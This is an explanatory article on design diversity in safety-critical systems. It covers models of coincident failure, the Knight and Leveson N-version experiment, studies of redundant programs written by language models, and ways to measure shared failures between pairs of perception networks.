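# Design diversity between machine-learning and classical components, and how to show that they fail differently

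## What a claim of design diversity says, and when it is true

Design diversity is the practice of building the redundant components of a system in different ways, so that one design error does not make them all fail. Engineers have used it in railway interlocking, in the flight controls of Airbus aircraft and in reactor protection, according to Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995). They adopted it because plain redundancy does little against design errors. A spare pump protects against wear, since two pumps seldom wear out at the same time. But a second copy of a program contains the same mistakes as the original, so an input that triggers a mistake in one triggers it in the other.

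The same idea now appears in systems that contain machine learning. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds people and vehicles in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on data. A classical component, such as a geometric algorithm, a rule set or a lookup table, does what people specified and wrote. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) make the same distinction between behaviour determined by data and behaviour determined by instructions in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by aerospace, railway and car engineers. Learned components do things that nobody knows how to program well, but their developers cannot check them line by line against a specification. So a designer adds a classical partner and argues that two such different components will rarely fail together. This is a claim about probability, and its truth depends on more than the difference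 in how the components were built.

### Three ways of pairing the components

For a vehicle that must stop for obstacles, each obstacle in its path is a demand, meaning an occasion when the vehicle needs its safety function. A joint failure is a demand on which both components fail. Which failures are dangerous depends on how the designers connect the two components.

In a parallel arrangement, both components are channels that each perform the whole detection task, and a voter combines their outputs. If either channel can stop the vehicle, a collision requires both to miss the same obstacle, but a false alarm from either also stops the vehicle. If the voter brakes only when both channels agree, there are few false alarms, but a miss by either channel can cause a collision. With three channels and a majority vote, two wrong channels outvote the right one. Bishop compares this triple with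 a pair that goes to a safe state whenever its channels disagree. If each program has an even chance of containing no fault, the triple has a fault-free majority half of the time, while the pair has at least one fault-free program three quarters of the time. However, the pair only works if there is a safe state to go to, as there is for a train but mostly not for an aircraft in flight.

In a primary with a monitor, the primary controls the vehicle, and the monitor checks its output and can override it. The arrangement fails dangerously when the primary produces an unsafe output and the monitor accepts it. Rejecting a good output is a nuisance if the override is a gentle stop, but a hazard if it is emergency braking on a motorway. The monitor's task can be much smaller than the primary's, such as checking that the path ahead is empty without identifying anything in it. A very simple monitor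 may even be "possibly perfect", meaning that one can give a probability that it never fails within its specification. Delseny and colleagues mention this arrangement as a solution for some cases, with the classical component providing safety and the learned one providing performance.

A system with a primary and a fallback also has a test that determines when to switch. In the recovery block, an older software version of this design, an acceptance test checks a program's result. If the test rejects the result, the system returns to its earlier state and runs a different program. Delseny and colleagues describe a similar modern design in which a decision block detects an error in a neural controller and switches to a controller with higher assurance but lower performance. Two combinations of failures are dangerous. The primary may fail without the test detecting it, or the test may detect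 the failure but the fallback may then fail too, because of the same situation that made the primary fail.

Monitors and fallbacks matter only on the demands that the primary gets wrong, and those demands are not a random sample. A fallback that works on 999 ordinary days out of a thousand may still be useless on the days when it has to take over. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) say that the main question about defensive code in general is how likely it is to fail at the same time as the thing it guards against.

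### Three claims that go by the same name

The weakest claim is that the components have different designs. An assessor can confirm by inspection that they share no code, that the teams worked separately, and that the sensors are of different types. This claim justifies expecting that the two components do not contain the identical bug. Delseny and colleagues list several such differences for learned components, along with the problem each should guard against: different training sets against corrupted data, different kinds of model against the weaknesses of one kind, and different hardware against hardware faults. They list no figures for how well any of these works. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, coined the term "diversity-seeking decision" because engineers kept confusing the decision to do things differently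 with its effect. Managers control these decisions but seldom know beforehand how they will affect the pattern of failures.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about the value of design diversity. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340, but that certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in the requirements.

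A stronger claim concerns behaviour: the components fail on different inputs. This is dissimilarity in the sense that matters for safety, and it comes in degrees. It justifies fitting the second component at all, because a pair of channels in which either can stop the vehicle then misses fewer obstacles than one channel alone. How many fewer depends on the overlap between the two sets of failures. (Taken literally, as "no input defeats both", the claim would put the joint failure probability at zero, which is better than independence. Safety arguments usually mean something looser.)

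The strongest claim in ordinary use is failure independence, which means that the probability of both components failing together equals the product of their separate failure probabilities. Bishop calls this a much stronger assumption than that separate developments produce different faults. If it holds and each component fails once in a thousand demands, both fail together once in a million. According to Littlewood and colleagues, a tester needs about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure to be 99% confident that a component fails no more than once in a thousand demands, and ten times as many for each tenfold reduction in the failure rate. Direct evidence for one in a million would therefore take about 4.6 million demands. Independence is attractive because, with it, two tests of 4,600 demands each appear to give the same result.

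### From two failure rates to a joint one

Whatever the relation between the components, the probability of joint failure is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Independence is the special case in which the last factor equals P(B fails). "Fails" means missing the obstacle for a channel, accepting an unsafe output for a monitor, and failing after the handover for a fallback.

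Engineers often express the dependence as a correlation instead. Write 1 for each demand on which a finished component fails and 0 for each on which it succeeds. The average of these values, weighted by how often each demand occurs in operation, is the component's failure probability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines the failure probability of a learned model in just this way, so the mathematics does not change when one of the components is a neural network. Littlewood and colleagues show that the joint failure probability of two such components is the product of their failure probabilities, pA and pB, plus the covariance of the two rows of ones and zeros. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has standard deviation √(p(1−p)), and a covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations. Hence

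P(A and B fail) = pA pB + r √(pA(1−pA) pB(1−pB)).

If both failure probabilities are 0.001 and r is 0.1, the product of the probabilities is 0.000001 and the correlation term is 0.1 × 0.000999, or about 0.0001. The joint probability is then about 0.0001, roughly a hundred times the product, and almost all of it comes from a correlation that many people would call weak. Equivalently, B fails on roughly one in ten of the demands on which A fails, compared with one in a thousand overall.

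Data on redundant hardware show that one in ten is not an extravagant guess. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, discusses the β-factor, which reliability engineers use for the probability that, when one hardware channel has failed, a common cause has made the others fail too. The data he cites put it between 0.07 and 0.4. He admits that they are scanty, and because they concern redundant hardware, they prove nothing about a neural network paired with a geometric algorithm.

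The correlation coefficient is an awkward measure for rare failures. Joint failure cannot have a negative probability, so in the example r cannot fall below about −0.001. The whole range from components that never fail together to components that fail independently lies between −0.001 and zero, so a correlation reported as 0.00 does not distinguish these cases. Bishop uses a measure that is easier to read, the dependency factor, which is the actual rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence would give. It is 1 for independent components and about 100 in the example. The dependence between failures, however it is measured, determines the worth of the second component. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes on autonomous vehicles, treats failure correlation as the key factor in how beneficial design diversity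 is.

If nobody knows anything about the dependence, the only safe figure for the pair is the failure probability of its better member.

### Why separate development does not produce independent failures

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 separately written programs gave strong evidence that keeping teams apart does not make their programs' failures statistically independent. Early builders of diverse software had tended to assume that it would. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why it does not, and the field still uses their explanation.

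They imagine the whole population of programs that programmers might write for a given task. For any demand x, let θ(x) be the proportion of that population that fails on it. This is the difficulty function (Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors). Now draw two programs from the population at random and separately, which is as independent as two developments can be. On a particular demand x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). In operation, though, the demand is itself a matter of chance, so one has to average over demands:

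P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E stands for the average over demands and Var for the variance. The first term on the right is the product that independence would give. The variance is positive unless every demand is equally hard, so two programs from one population fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers had no contact.

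Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half of the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. The tosses do not influence each other, but tails on one coin suggests that the 0.6 condition holds, which makes tails on the other more likely. Similarly, one component's failure is evidence that the demand was hard, which makes the other component more likely to fail.

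The excess can be far larger than in the coin case, because real difficulty is close to zero on most inputs and high on a few. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy case with five demands and four possible programs. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. A pair fails with probability 0.0037, which is about 110 times what independence would give and only about a third lower than for one program. Eckhardt and Lee ask how many programs a majority-voting system needs to bring its failure probability below one in a billion, when single programs average two failures in ten thousand. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. Under a difficulty distribution that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable, the system needs seventeen. They had no data for that distribution, so the seventeen is an illustration. A low failure rate is not evidence that components are nearly independent,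 because rare failures can all fall on the same demands.

So far both programs come from one development method. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for two methods, each with a difficulty function of its own, θA and θB. This is the version that applies to a learned component beside a classical one, and the derivation is short. On a given demand x the two fail separately, so that both fail with probability θA(x) θB(x). Write each difficulty as its average plus a deviation: θA(x) = pA + dA(x) and θB(x) = pB + dB(x). Multiplying out gives

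θA(x) θB(x) = pA pB + pA dB(x) + pB dA(x) + dA(x) dB(x).

Now average over demands. Deviations from an average themselves average to zero, so the two middle terms vanish. The average of dA(x) dB(x) is, by definition, the covariance of the two difficulty functions. What remains is

P(A and B fail) = pA pB + Cov(θA, θB).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is positive when the demands that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which the two difficulty functions are the same, and Littlewood and colleagues regard it as the pessimistic extreme of the more general model.

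Nobody can write down the difficulty function θ of a real task. Estimating it for hand-written software would require running many separately developed programs on each demand. This is somewhat more practical for a learned component, because a team with enough computing time can train the same kind of network many times on resampled data and count how many of the trained networks fail on a given image. That gives an estimate of θ for the learned component, but θ for the classical component remains unknown.

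### Fog and low sun

Grouping demands makes difficulty easier to handle. Littlewood (1996) replaces individual inputs with operating environments, assumes that components fail independently within each environment, and derives the same formula. For an obstacle detector, the environment can be the weather.

In this invented example, each component has one weak condition, which accounts for 1% of demands. The component fails on 10% of demands in that condition and on 0.01% of demands in all others, so its overall failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0011. Within any one condition, a failure of one component makes a failure of the other no more likely. The two columns of the table differ only in which condition is weak for B.

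| Joint failures per billion demands | Both weak in fog | A weak in fog, B weak in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| In fog | 100,000 | 100 |
| In low sun | under 1 | 100 |
| In all other conditions | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100,010 | 210 |
| Total if failures were independent | 1,208 | 1,208 |
| Ratio to independence | about 83 | about 0.17 |

A tester who measured each component alone, over all weathers, would get 0.0011 all four times and could not tell the columns apart. Yet one pair fails nearly 480 times as often as the other, even though its correlation r is only 0.09.

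The right-hand column gives the strongest case for pairing a learned component with a classical one. A network tends to fail where its training data were sparse or unlike the current scene. A geometric algorithm fails where the world breaks one of its built-in assumptions, for instance that the road is flat or that obstacles reflect laser light. There is no obvious reason why these two sources of error should make the same inputs hard. Two networks trained on the same data are more likely to fail on the same inputs, because the same images were rare for both, and their situation is close to the one Eckhardt and Lee describe. Littlewood and Miller's theorems also favour the mixed pair. In redundant systems where one working component is enough, and where the methods are otherwise equally good, using different methods gives a lower joint failure probability on average.

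The advantage does not carry over to majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct three equally reliable methods for which a mixed triple does worse than three versions from a single method. The advantage also requires the methods to be equally good, which is hard to achieve. Delseny and colleagues observe that engineers generally use machine learning for functions that no classical technique performs as well, so the classical partner will often be weaker. If it is weak enough, it will fail so often that its failures include many of the demands on which the learned component fails, and a second learned component might work better.

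A camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, both depend on light that crosses the air between the vehicle and the obstacle. Dense fog removes information before either algorithm runs, and no difference between the algorithms can restore it. The two difficulty functions therefore rise together for some inputs, for reasons unrelated to the software's design.

A small shared weakness is enough to remove the advantage shown in the good column. If A is still weak in fog and B in low sun, but B fails on 1% of demands in fog instead of 0.01%, the joint failure rate rises from 0.17 times the independent figure to 7.7 times. The pair matches independence when B fails on about 0.11% of demands in fog, which is close to B's average over all weathers. The pair therefore does worse than independence unless B is at least as good in A's bad weather as it is in general. A difference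 in design can support an argument that B's *main* weakness lies elsewhere, but that argument does not show that B meets this condition.

The example also optimistically assumes that the components fail independently within each condition. Littlewood and colleagues split the covariance into a part between classes of demands and a part within them. They expect the part within classes to be positive in most cases, because similar demands pose similar problems to both developers. Fog, for example, varies in density. Suppose both components fail on every demand in the densest tenth of the fog and on none in the rest. Each still fails on 10% of demands in fog, as in the table, but they now always fail together, and the joint failure rate rises from 83 times the independent figure to about 830 times. Littlewood and colleagues would therefore let a regulator use the sum over conditions, computed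 as in the table, only as a limit on what a developer may claim, since the true joint failure probability is probably higher.

The attractive results in the right-hand column depend on a negative covariance. In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues accepted that this is possible but saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They concluded that the level of dependence "cannot simply be assumed, but must be measured". For the vehicle in the example, this means measuring how often B fails in the conditions where A is weak. By the testing figures above, showing with 99% confidence that B fails on no more than 0.1% of demands in fog takes about 4,600 foggy demands without a failure. Only one demand in a hundred occurs in fog, so collecting that many in ordinary operation would take about 460,000 demands. A team can seek out fog instead, but only if it already knows that A is weak there.

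## Independently written programs that failed together

The models of Eckhardt and Lee and of Littlewood and Miller explain why separate development need not produce independent failures, but they do not establish how large the effect is. Measuring it requires many programs for the same task and enough tests to see rare failures coincide. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported an experiment designed for this purpose. It examined N-version programming, in which a system runs several separately written programs and uses the majority's output.

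### The launch interceptor experiment

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read up to 100 points representing radar echoes, check fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed. They told the students not to discuss the project and answered questions by email to avoid giving hints in conversation. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used a different set of tests for each program because a common set would have filtered out shared faults.

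Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. Each program computed 241 values per input, and any wrong value counted as a failure. They estimated that a million inputs, each representing an unusual radar event, correspond to about twenty years of operation.

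The 27 programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. Yet on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Two failed together on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, four on 242, and five or more on the remaining 119. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some coincidences would occur even if failures were independent, so the test compares the observed number with the expected one. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independence gives

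P(no program fails) = P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

With the measured failure rates, the last line predicts about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* gives the same figure. If the programs failed independently, the standard deviation of that count would be about 11. The observed count was 1,255, about ten times the prediction and 100.51 standard deviations above it. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

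Individual pairs differ widely from this overall factor. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them, whereas 0.3 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently. In a system that fails only when both programs fail, adding program 20 would have prevented none of program 8's failures. Program 22, the least reliable, shared only 52 of its 9,656 failures with program 3, about twice the number expected under independence. An average over a population is therefore a poor guide to the particular pair that a safety argument is about.

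### Ambiguous specifications and hard inputs

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half involved two or more programs. One condition requires the program to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of these programs failed 231 times as a result and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision they give different answers in borderline cases.

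Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared faults came from an ambiguous specification. Later accounts do not always reflect this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists shared readings of ambiguous specifications among the causes that the 1986 experiment revealed. Knight and Leveson considered other explanations more likely. Some parts of the task may be hard for everyone, and in a questionnaire the students named surprisingly similar parts as the most difficult. Compilers and tests may also catch the careless mistakes peculiar to one programmer but miss subtle misconceptions that many people share. If so, testing can lower the number of faults while raising the proportion that programs have in common.

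Clarifying the specification can remove an ambiguity, but it doesn't make a hard input easier. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for writing and running code, and found both causes. Most failures came from two conditions that require the smallest circle enclosing three points. The specification is clear here, but the geometry is easy to get wrong. Many of the generated programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be enormous when the points lie almost in a line, even though a small circle would enclose them.

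Two other conditions concern angles, and the specification leaves open whether to compare the angle or 360° minus the angle. The prescribed rounding makes the two comparisons give different answers near the threshold. Ron and colleagues call this an ambiguity. Knight and Leveson had blamed the very similar cosine mistake on the programmers' weak grasp of numerical analysis, so whether such a fault counts as an ambiguity or a programmer's mistake depends partly on what one expects a programmer to know.

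### The dispute over development practice

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of their method. They regarded it as a casual classroom exercise on a small problem, without the isolation rules, controlled communication and systematic testing that N-version programming requires. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults before acceptance. As evidence, he and Lyu cited a flight-control experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that produced six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

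In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed the method as Avizienis had published it, and that their programs failed less often than those of any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The flight-control experiment had not tested independence, because it counted similar faults rather than joint failures. In the 1986 programs, even seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code often caused failures on the same input. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults, two of which formed an identical pair. That is a far higher proportion than before acceptance, though five faults are too few to establish a trend.

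Joseph also argued that if two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and the system does not output a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no output when it should. Who is right depends on whether the system has a safe state to go to.

An experiment with a more controlled process tests the objection better. In 1985, NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored one in which twenty teams of two, at four universities, each spent ten weeks writing a program to estimate a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may have failed. The teams submitted more than 200 questions about the specification, which *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance* reproduces. According to Knight and Leveson, the development method closely resembled that of the UCLA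 flight-control experiment. The programs then went through 1,196 certification tests and more than 900,000 tests that simulated operation. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including Kelly himself, analysed the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Avizienis's side could still object that the NASA specification was faulty at first. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) provides the best experimental support for this objection. It describes a repeat with the corrected specification, in which 34 student teams in Hong Kong wrote programs for the same task. Thirty of the programs passed all 100,000 operational tests. The other four produced 57 joint failures, compared with the roughly 63 expected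 from the published failure counts if the programs had failed independently.

| Pair of programs | Observed joint failures | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 |

The total agrees with independence partly by luck. One pair of programs failed together three times as often as expected, and another pair never failed together. Programs 22 and 29 failed in mostly different situations. Program 29 failed only in exceptional states of the sensor system, while program 22 failed mainly when one more sensor failed during operation. With only four failing programs, a slightly different set of faults could have made the total much higher or lower.

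Separate teams in the Hong Kong experiment also made similar mistakes. During acceptance testing, Cai and colleagues found fifteen categories of related faults, and one of them, a wrong setting of the display mode, appeared in 13 of the 34 programs. The acceptance test used about 1,200 inputs, six times as many as Knight and Leveson used, and exposed these faults before the operational tests began. The display module was the simplest part of the task, and the specification described it clearly. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers gave it too little attention. An input can therefore be "hard" in the sense of the difficulty function without being intellectually demanding.

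Better practice thus reduced the number of shared faults, mostly by finding them, but it may miss some. Knight and Leveson cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused joint failures, and they suggest that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

### Programs written by language models

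Cost used to limit these experiments because each version needed a programmer or a team. Language models have removed most of that cost. Ron and colleagues generated 69 versions of the launch interceptor program with combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). The models included versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini, Qwen and Gemma. As in the 1986 experiment, a program had to pass 200 tests to qualify, and 48 did.

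On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Changing the programming language did not help. The Python, Rust and Pascal groups each had 419 joint failures. Because all 48 programs together had only 429, the three groups must have had their joint failures on almost the same inputs.

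Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models, among them GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-v3.2, solve 224 competitive programming problems in five languages with three styles of prompt. This produced up to 900 programs per problem. After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, they compared the rest in pairs. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, about 72% did. Programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models, while the style of prompt made almost no difference.

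They also read about 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs that fail differently on a limited test set may therefore still share a misconception, and other inputs could make them all fail together.

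These results may not hold for every current model. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest frontier systems, and they acknowledge that the problems date from 2021 and may have appeared in the training data. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, so dependence could change as models improve.

### How much redundancy gains without independence

Redundancy can still help when programs do not fail independently, an argument that Ron and colleagues take from earlier work by Hatton. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from their 48 programs and applied majority voting. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, but the rest averaged about 416 failures per million inputs, no better than a single program, because two programs with the same fault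 outvote a correct third.

Nogueira and colleagues express such gains as "redundancy effectiveness", the share of the improvement expected under independence that voting actually achieves:

redundancy effectiveness = (R_voted − R_single) / (R_independent − R_single).

Here R_single is the average reliability of the individual programs, R_voted is the reliability of the voting group, and R_independent is the reliability the group would have if its members failed independently. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting improved reliability as much as it would have with independent failures, and 0 means that it did not improve reliability. A group counts as correct on a problem only if its majority passes every test. By this standard, average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. The effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and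 0.44 with five. When all three programs came from the same model, it was 0.27.

One can calculate a similar share per input for the older experiments. The table below gives failures per million inputs. The figures for independent failure are approximate calculations from the published failure rates, and the NASA row assumes that the programs are equally reliable.

| Experiment | One program | Majority of three | Majority of three if independent | Share of possible gain |
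|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 702 | 40 | 1 | 94% |
| NASA, 20 programs | 6,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% |
| Ron and colleagues | 387 | 131 | 0.3 | 66% |

(These shares are not comparable with the 0.43 of Nogueira and colleagues, who score whole problems and not single inputs.)

In the 1986 experiment, voting achieved 94% of the possible gain, yet the voting groups failed nearly forty times as often as they would have if the programs had failed independently. The 94% figure is useful for judging whether the extra programs were worth having. But a safety case that multiplied the programs' failure probabilities would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly forty, or more than four hundred for the programs of Ron and colleagues.

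A group of programs can be more reliable than its average member without being more reliable than its best one, although developers may not know in advance which program is best. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the most reliable pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Arrangements other than voting may help more. *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) used the twenty NASA programs to compare voting with recovery blocks. Recovery blocks did better, provided that the acceptance test that triggers the switch fails independently of the programs.

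### Pairs from two different sources

The earlier experiments drew their programs from similar sources. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired human-written programs with programs written by language models, which is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case of two development methods. For three short mathematical tasks, they used thousands of old submissions to an online programming contest site and programs from 14 models. A pair fails only if both programs fail on the same test. To study reliable programs, the researchers discarded the worst ones until the average failure probability fell to a chosen level.

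For a task called Factovisors, which asks whether one number divides the factorial of another, they set the failure rate of a single program at one in 100,000. Two human-written programs then failed together 212 times less often than one program fails alone. The factor was 119 for two model-written programs and 407 for a mixed pair, one of each. Independence would have given a factor of 100,000, so even the mixed pair, the best of the three, failed together about 250 times as often as independence predicts. In another task, 3n+1, some groups of mixed pairs failed together less often than independence predicts, which is the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

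The very large factors should be treated with caution because, as Almeida and colleagues note, once most faulty programs are gone, one remaining fault can dominate the result and inflate the factor. When they paired human programs with all valid model-written programs, without selecting for reliability, the mixed pairs improved on a single program by factors of only about 2.3, 8.2 and 15 in the three tasks.

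The 3n+1 task also shows that a difference between sources can depend on one detail of the specification. The program receives two numbers, i and j, and has to examine all the numbers between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models about 2.5%. The tests combined every i from 1 to 100 with every j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of these combinations. Many people had probably assumed that the smaller number comes first. The models may have handled this case correctly because contest problems of this kind, and discussions of them, have long been online. If so, the difference reflects knowledge of one exercise and might not recur in a new task.

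### What carries over to a learned and a classical component

All of these experiments paired programs that execute fixed instructions, whether a person or a language model wrote them. None included a component that computes its output from trained weights while it runs.

A shared specification can still make a machine-learning component and a classical one fail together. If the requirements for a train's obstacle detector do not mention branches hanging above the rails, the people who label the training images may leave such branches unmarked, and the programmer of the classical detector may write no rule for them. Both components would miss the branch, and a test based on the same requirements would not count this as a failure. Inputs that are hard for any method, such as scenes in dense fog, can also make both components fail.

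The ratios found in these experiments, such as ten or four hundred, do not carry over to a camera network beside a lidar algorithm. Many of the joint failures came from exact mistakes, such as the wrong circle, which made separate programs fail on identical sets of inputs. A neural network is unlikely to reproduce a classical component's wrong formula so precisely. The two may also use different sensors, whereas the programs in each experiment received the same data. These differences could weaken the dependence, but the experiments did not measure them. An evaluator can still use Knight and Leveson's method, which is to run both components on the same demands and compare the number of joint failures with the number that independence predicts. Knight and Leveson could do this a million times because a reference program supplied the correct answers. For real-world obstacles, someone has to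 establish independently what was there.

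## Measuring shared failures in redundant perception systems

Tests of neural networks that classify images can use public test collections in place of Knight and Leveson's reference program, because people have already labelled every image. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks on the same 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of their pairs illustrates the usual measures of dependence.

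### Four measures from one table

One network in this pair was fully connected, meaning that each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The other was convolutional, meaning that it applies small filters across the whole image. Doran and Reif give the percentage of images that each network got right and the percentage that both got right. These imply the following counts.

| | Convolutional right | Convolutional wrong | Total |
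|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected right | 9,823 | 17 | 9,840 |
| Fully connected wrong | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| Total | 9,958 | 42 | 10,000 |

The joint failure rate is 25 in 10,000 images, or 0.25%. The separate failure rates are 1.6% and 0.42%, so if the failures were independent, we would expect 0.7 joint failures in 10,000 images. The dependency factor, which is the ratio of observed to expected joint failures, is therefore about 37.

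The probability that B fails, given that A has failed, depends on which network is A. The convolutional network failed on 25 of the 160 images that the fully connected one got wrong (16%), while the fully connected network failed on 25 of the 42 that the convolutional one got wrong (60%). A designer who wants to use the fully connected network as a backup for the convolutional one needs the second figure, because the backup would matter only on images that the convolutional network gets wrong. The fully connected network is right on 98.4% of all images, but on only about 40% of those.

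The failure correlation r, from the formula in the first section, is 0.30.

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a statistic for the agreement between two judges, applied to successes and failures:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The two networks agreed, meaning that both were right or both were wrong, on 98.48% of the images. Independent failures would give an expected agreement of 97.99%, so κ is 0.24. A κ of 0 means that the components fail independently, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs.

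Neither r nor κ can reach 1 when the failure rates differ. If all 42 failures of the convolutional network had been among the other network's 160, r would be only 0.51 and κ 0.41. Either measure can therefore be moderate even when the worse component fails every time the better one does, and so covers none of its failures. Publishing all four counts is safest because readers can calculate every other measure from them.

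Overall agreement is a much worse guide. In the MNIST pair, half a percentage point of agreement separates independence from a dependency factor of 37. The reason is that two reliable components agree on nearly everything simply because both are nearly always right. The next table shows this for two imaginary components that each fail on 100 of 10,000 demands. (Because their failure rates are equal, r and κ are the same.)

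| Joint failures | Overall agreement | P(B fails, given A has failed) | r and κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.00% | 0% | −0.01 |
| 1 (independence) | 98.02% | 1% | 0 |
| 20 | 98.40% | 20% | 0.19 |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Two components with a reported agreement of 98% might never fail together, or they might fail together twenty times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Two components can also fail on the same input in different ways. On 19 of the 25 images that both networks got wrong, they gave the same wrong digit, so a voter that compares their answers would accept it. On the other six, they gave different digits, and the voter would detect the disagreement. Requiring agreement therefore cut undetected errors from 42, for the convolutional network alone, to 19, but left 158 images without a decision. Joint failures are harder to detect in obstacle detection,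 because two detectors that both miss an obstacle always give the same wrong answer, that nothing is there.

### What makes networks share failures

In the MNIST tests, networks of the same kind shared more of their failures than networks of different kinds. Two fully connected networks that differed only in the number of bits they used for intermediate values failed on 160 and 151 images, and 126 images were in both sets.

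In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) investigated which differences reduce the overlap. They trained pairs of small convolutional networks on two collections, EMNIST (handwritten letters) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs of animals and machines). The networks in a pair could have the same or different training data, architectures and methods of setting the initial weights. They tried all eight combinations, ten times each.

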